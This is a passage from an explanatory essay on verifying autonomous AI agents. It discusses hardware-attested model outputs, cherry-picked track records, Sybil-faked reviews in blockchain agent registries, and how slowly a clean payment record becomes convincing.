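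The largest model in their experiments had fewer than 15 million weights. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to language models with about 4 to 8 billion weights, using Intel's TDX together with an NVIDIA graphics processor. Like the earlier system, it can attest how a model was trained, but not what the model learned. It can also attest test scores, single answers and whole conversations. For a conversation, the quote covers hashes of the model, the latest question and answer, and everything earlier in the conversation.

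Proofs of this kind could have helped the makers of tee_hee_he, who had to trust OpenRouter to pass its queries to the right model. An investigator could also use them to confirm what the model had read, by checking a saved transcript against the hash. But a proof that the model wrote "this park will serve 400 teenagers" doesn't show that the claim is true.

A single proven answer from Llama-3.1-8B took 43 seconds instead of 15, mainly because the enclave had to hash the whole model. Over a session of 50 questions, proofs added only about 13% to the total time. Either delay would matter little for an agent that decides once a week.

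Chantasantitam and colleagues also used Tamarin, a program that checks security protocols, to verify that a malicious host cannot forge or replay the evidence. The analysis assumes that the hardware works and excludes physical attacks, so it doesn't cover the interposers that researchers have used to forge Intel quotes. Verifiers also need a trusted authority to tell them which hashes belong to which models and data.

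### Track records

A track record is evidence of how the whole agent, including its prompt, tools and memory, deals with real applicants. This evidence is more informative when the agent is independent. If an operator can step in, the agent's good record may be due to the operator, who might leave or lose interest. A sealed agent's record reflects its own program and whatever people have given it to read.

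A developer can still choose which record to show. Suppose she seals 60 agents that trade cryptocurrency at random, each with an even chance of making a profit in any month. The chance that a given agent makes a profit six months in a row is 1 in 64, so the chance that at least one of them does is

1 − (63/64)⁶⁰ ≈ 61%

She can advertise that agent with a genuine record and a valid quote, although it has no skill at all.

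Customer reviews are even easier to fake. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines feedback on AI agents in public registries on three blockchains. It flags 73.5% of reviewers on Ethereum, 59.2% on BNB Smart Chain and 90.6% on Base as suspected *Sybils*, accounts that pretend to be independent but act for the same person. The median cost of faking feedback was under six cents on Ethereum and under half a cent on the other two. Few reviews came with evidence that the reviewer had ever used the agent. If the flagged reviews are removed, 15.8% of the rated agents on Ethereum have no valid feedback left, and the figures for the other two chains are 77.9% and 86.8%.

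One person Hu and colleagues interviewed wanted agents to have ratings like those of chess players, along with proofs of how the agents made their decisions. Proofs would make it harder to invent an agent's history, but they wouldn't make the reviewers impartial. The winners know the most about the grants agent's payments, and they have good reason to praise it. A signed log can show that the village library received $1,000, but someone has to visit the library to find out whether it bought any books.

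Even an honest record takes a long time to become convincing. Suppose an agent has made n payments, none of them harmful. The highest rate of harmful payments that would still produce such a clean record 5% of the time is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

After 20 payments this rate is about 14%, and after 100 it is about 3%. The grants agent has enough money for exactly 100 payments, so by the time donors can be that confident in it, it will have spent all its money.
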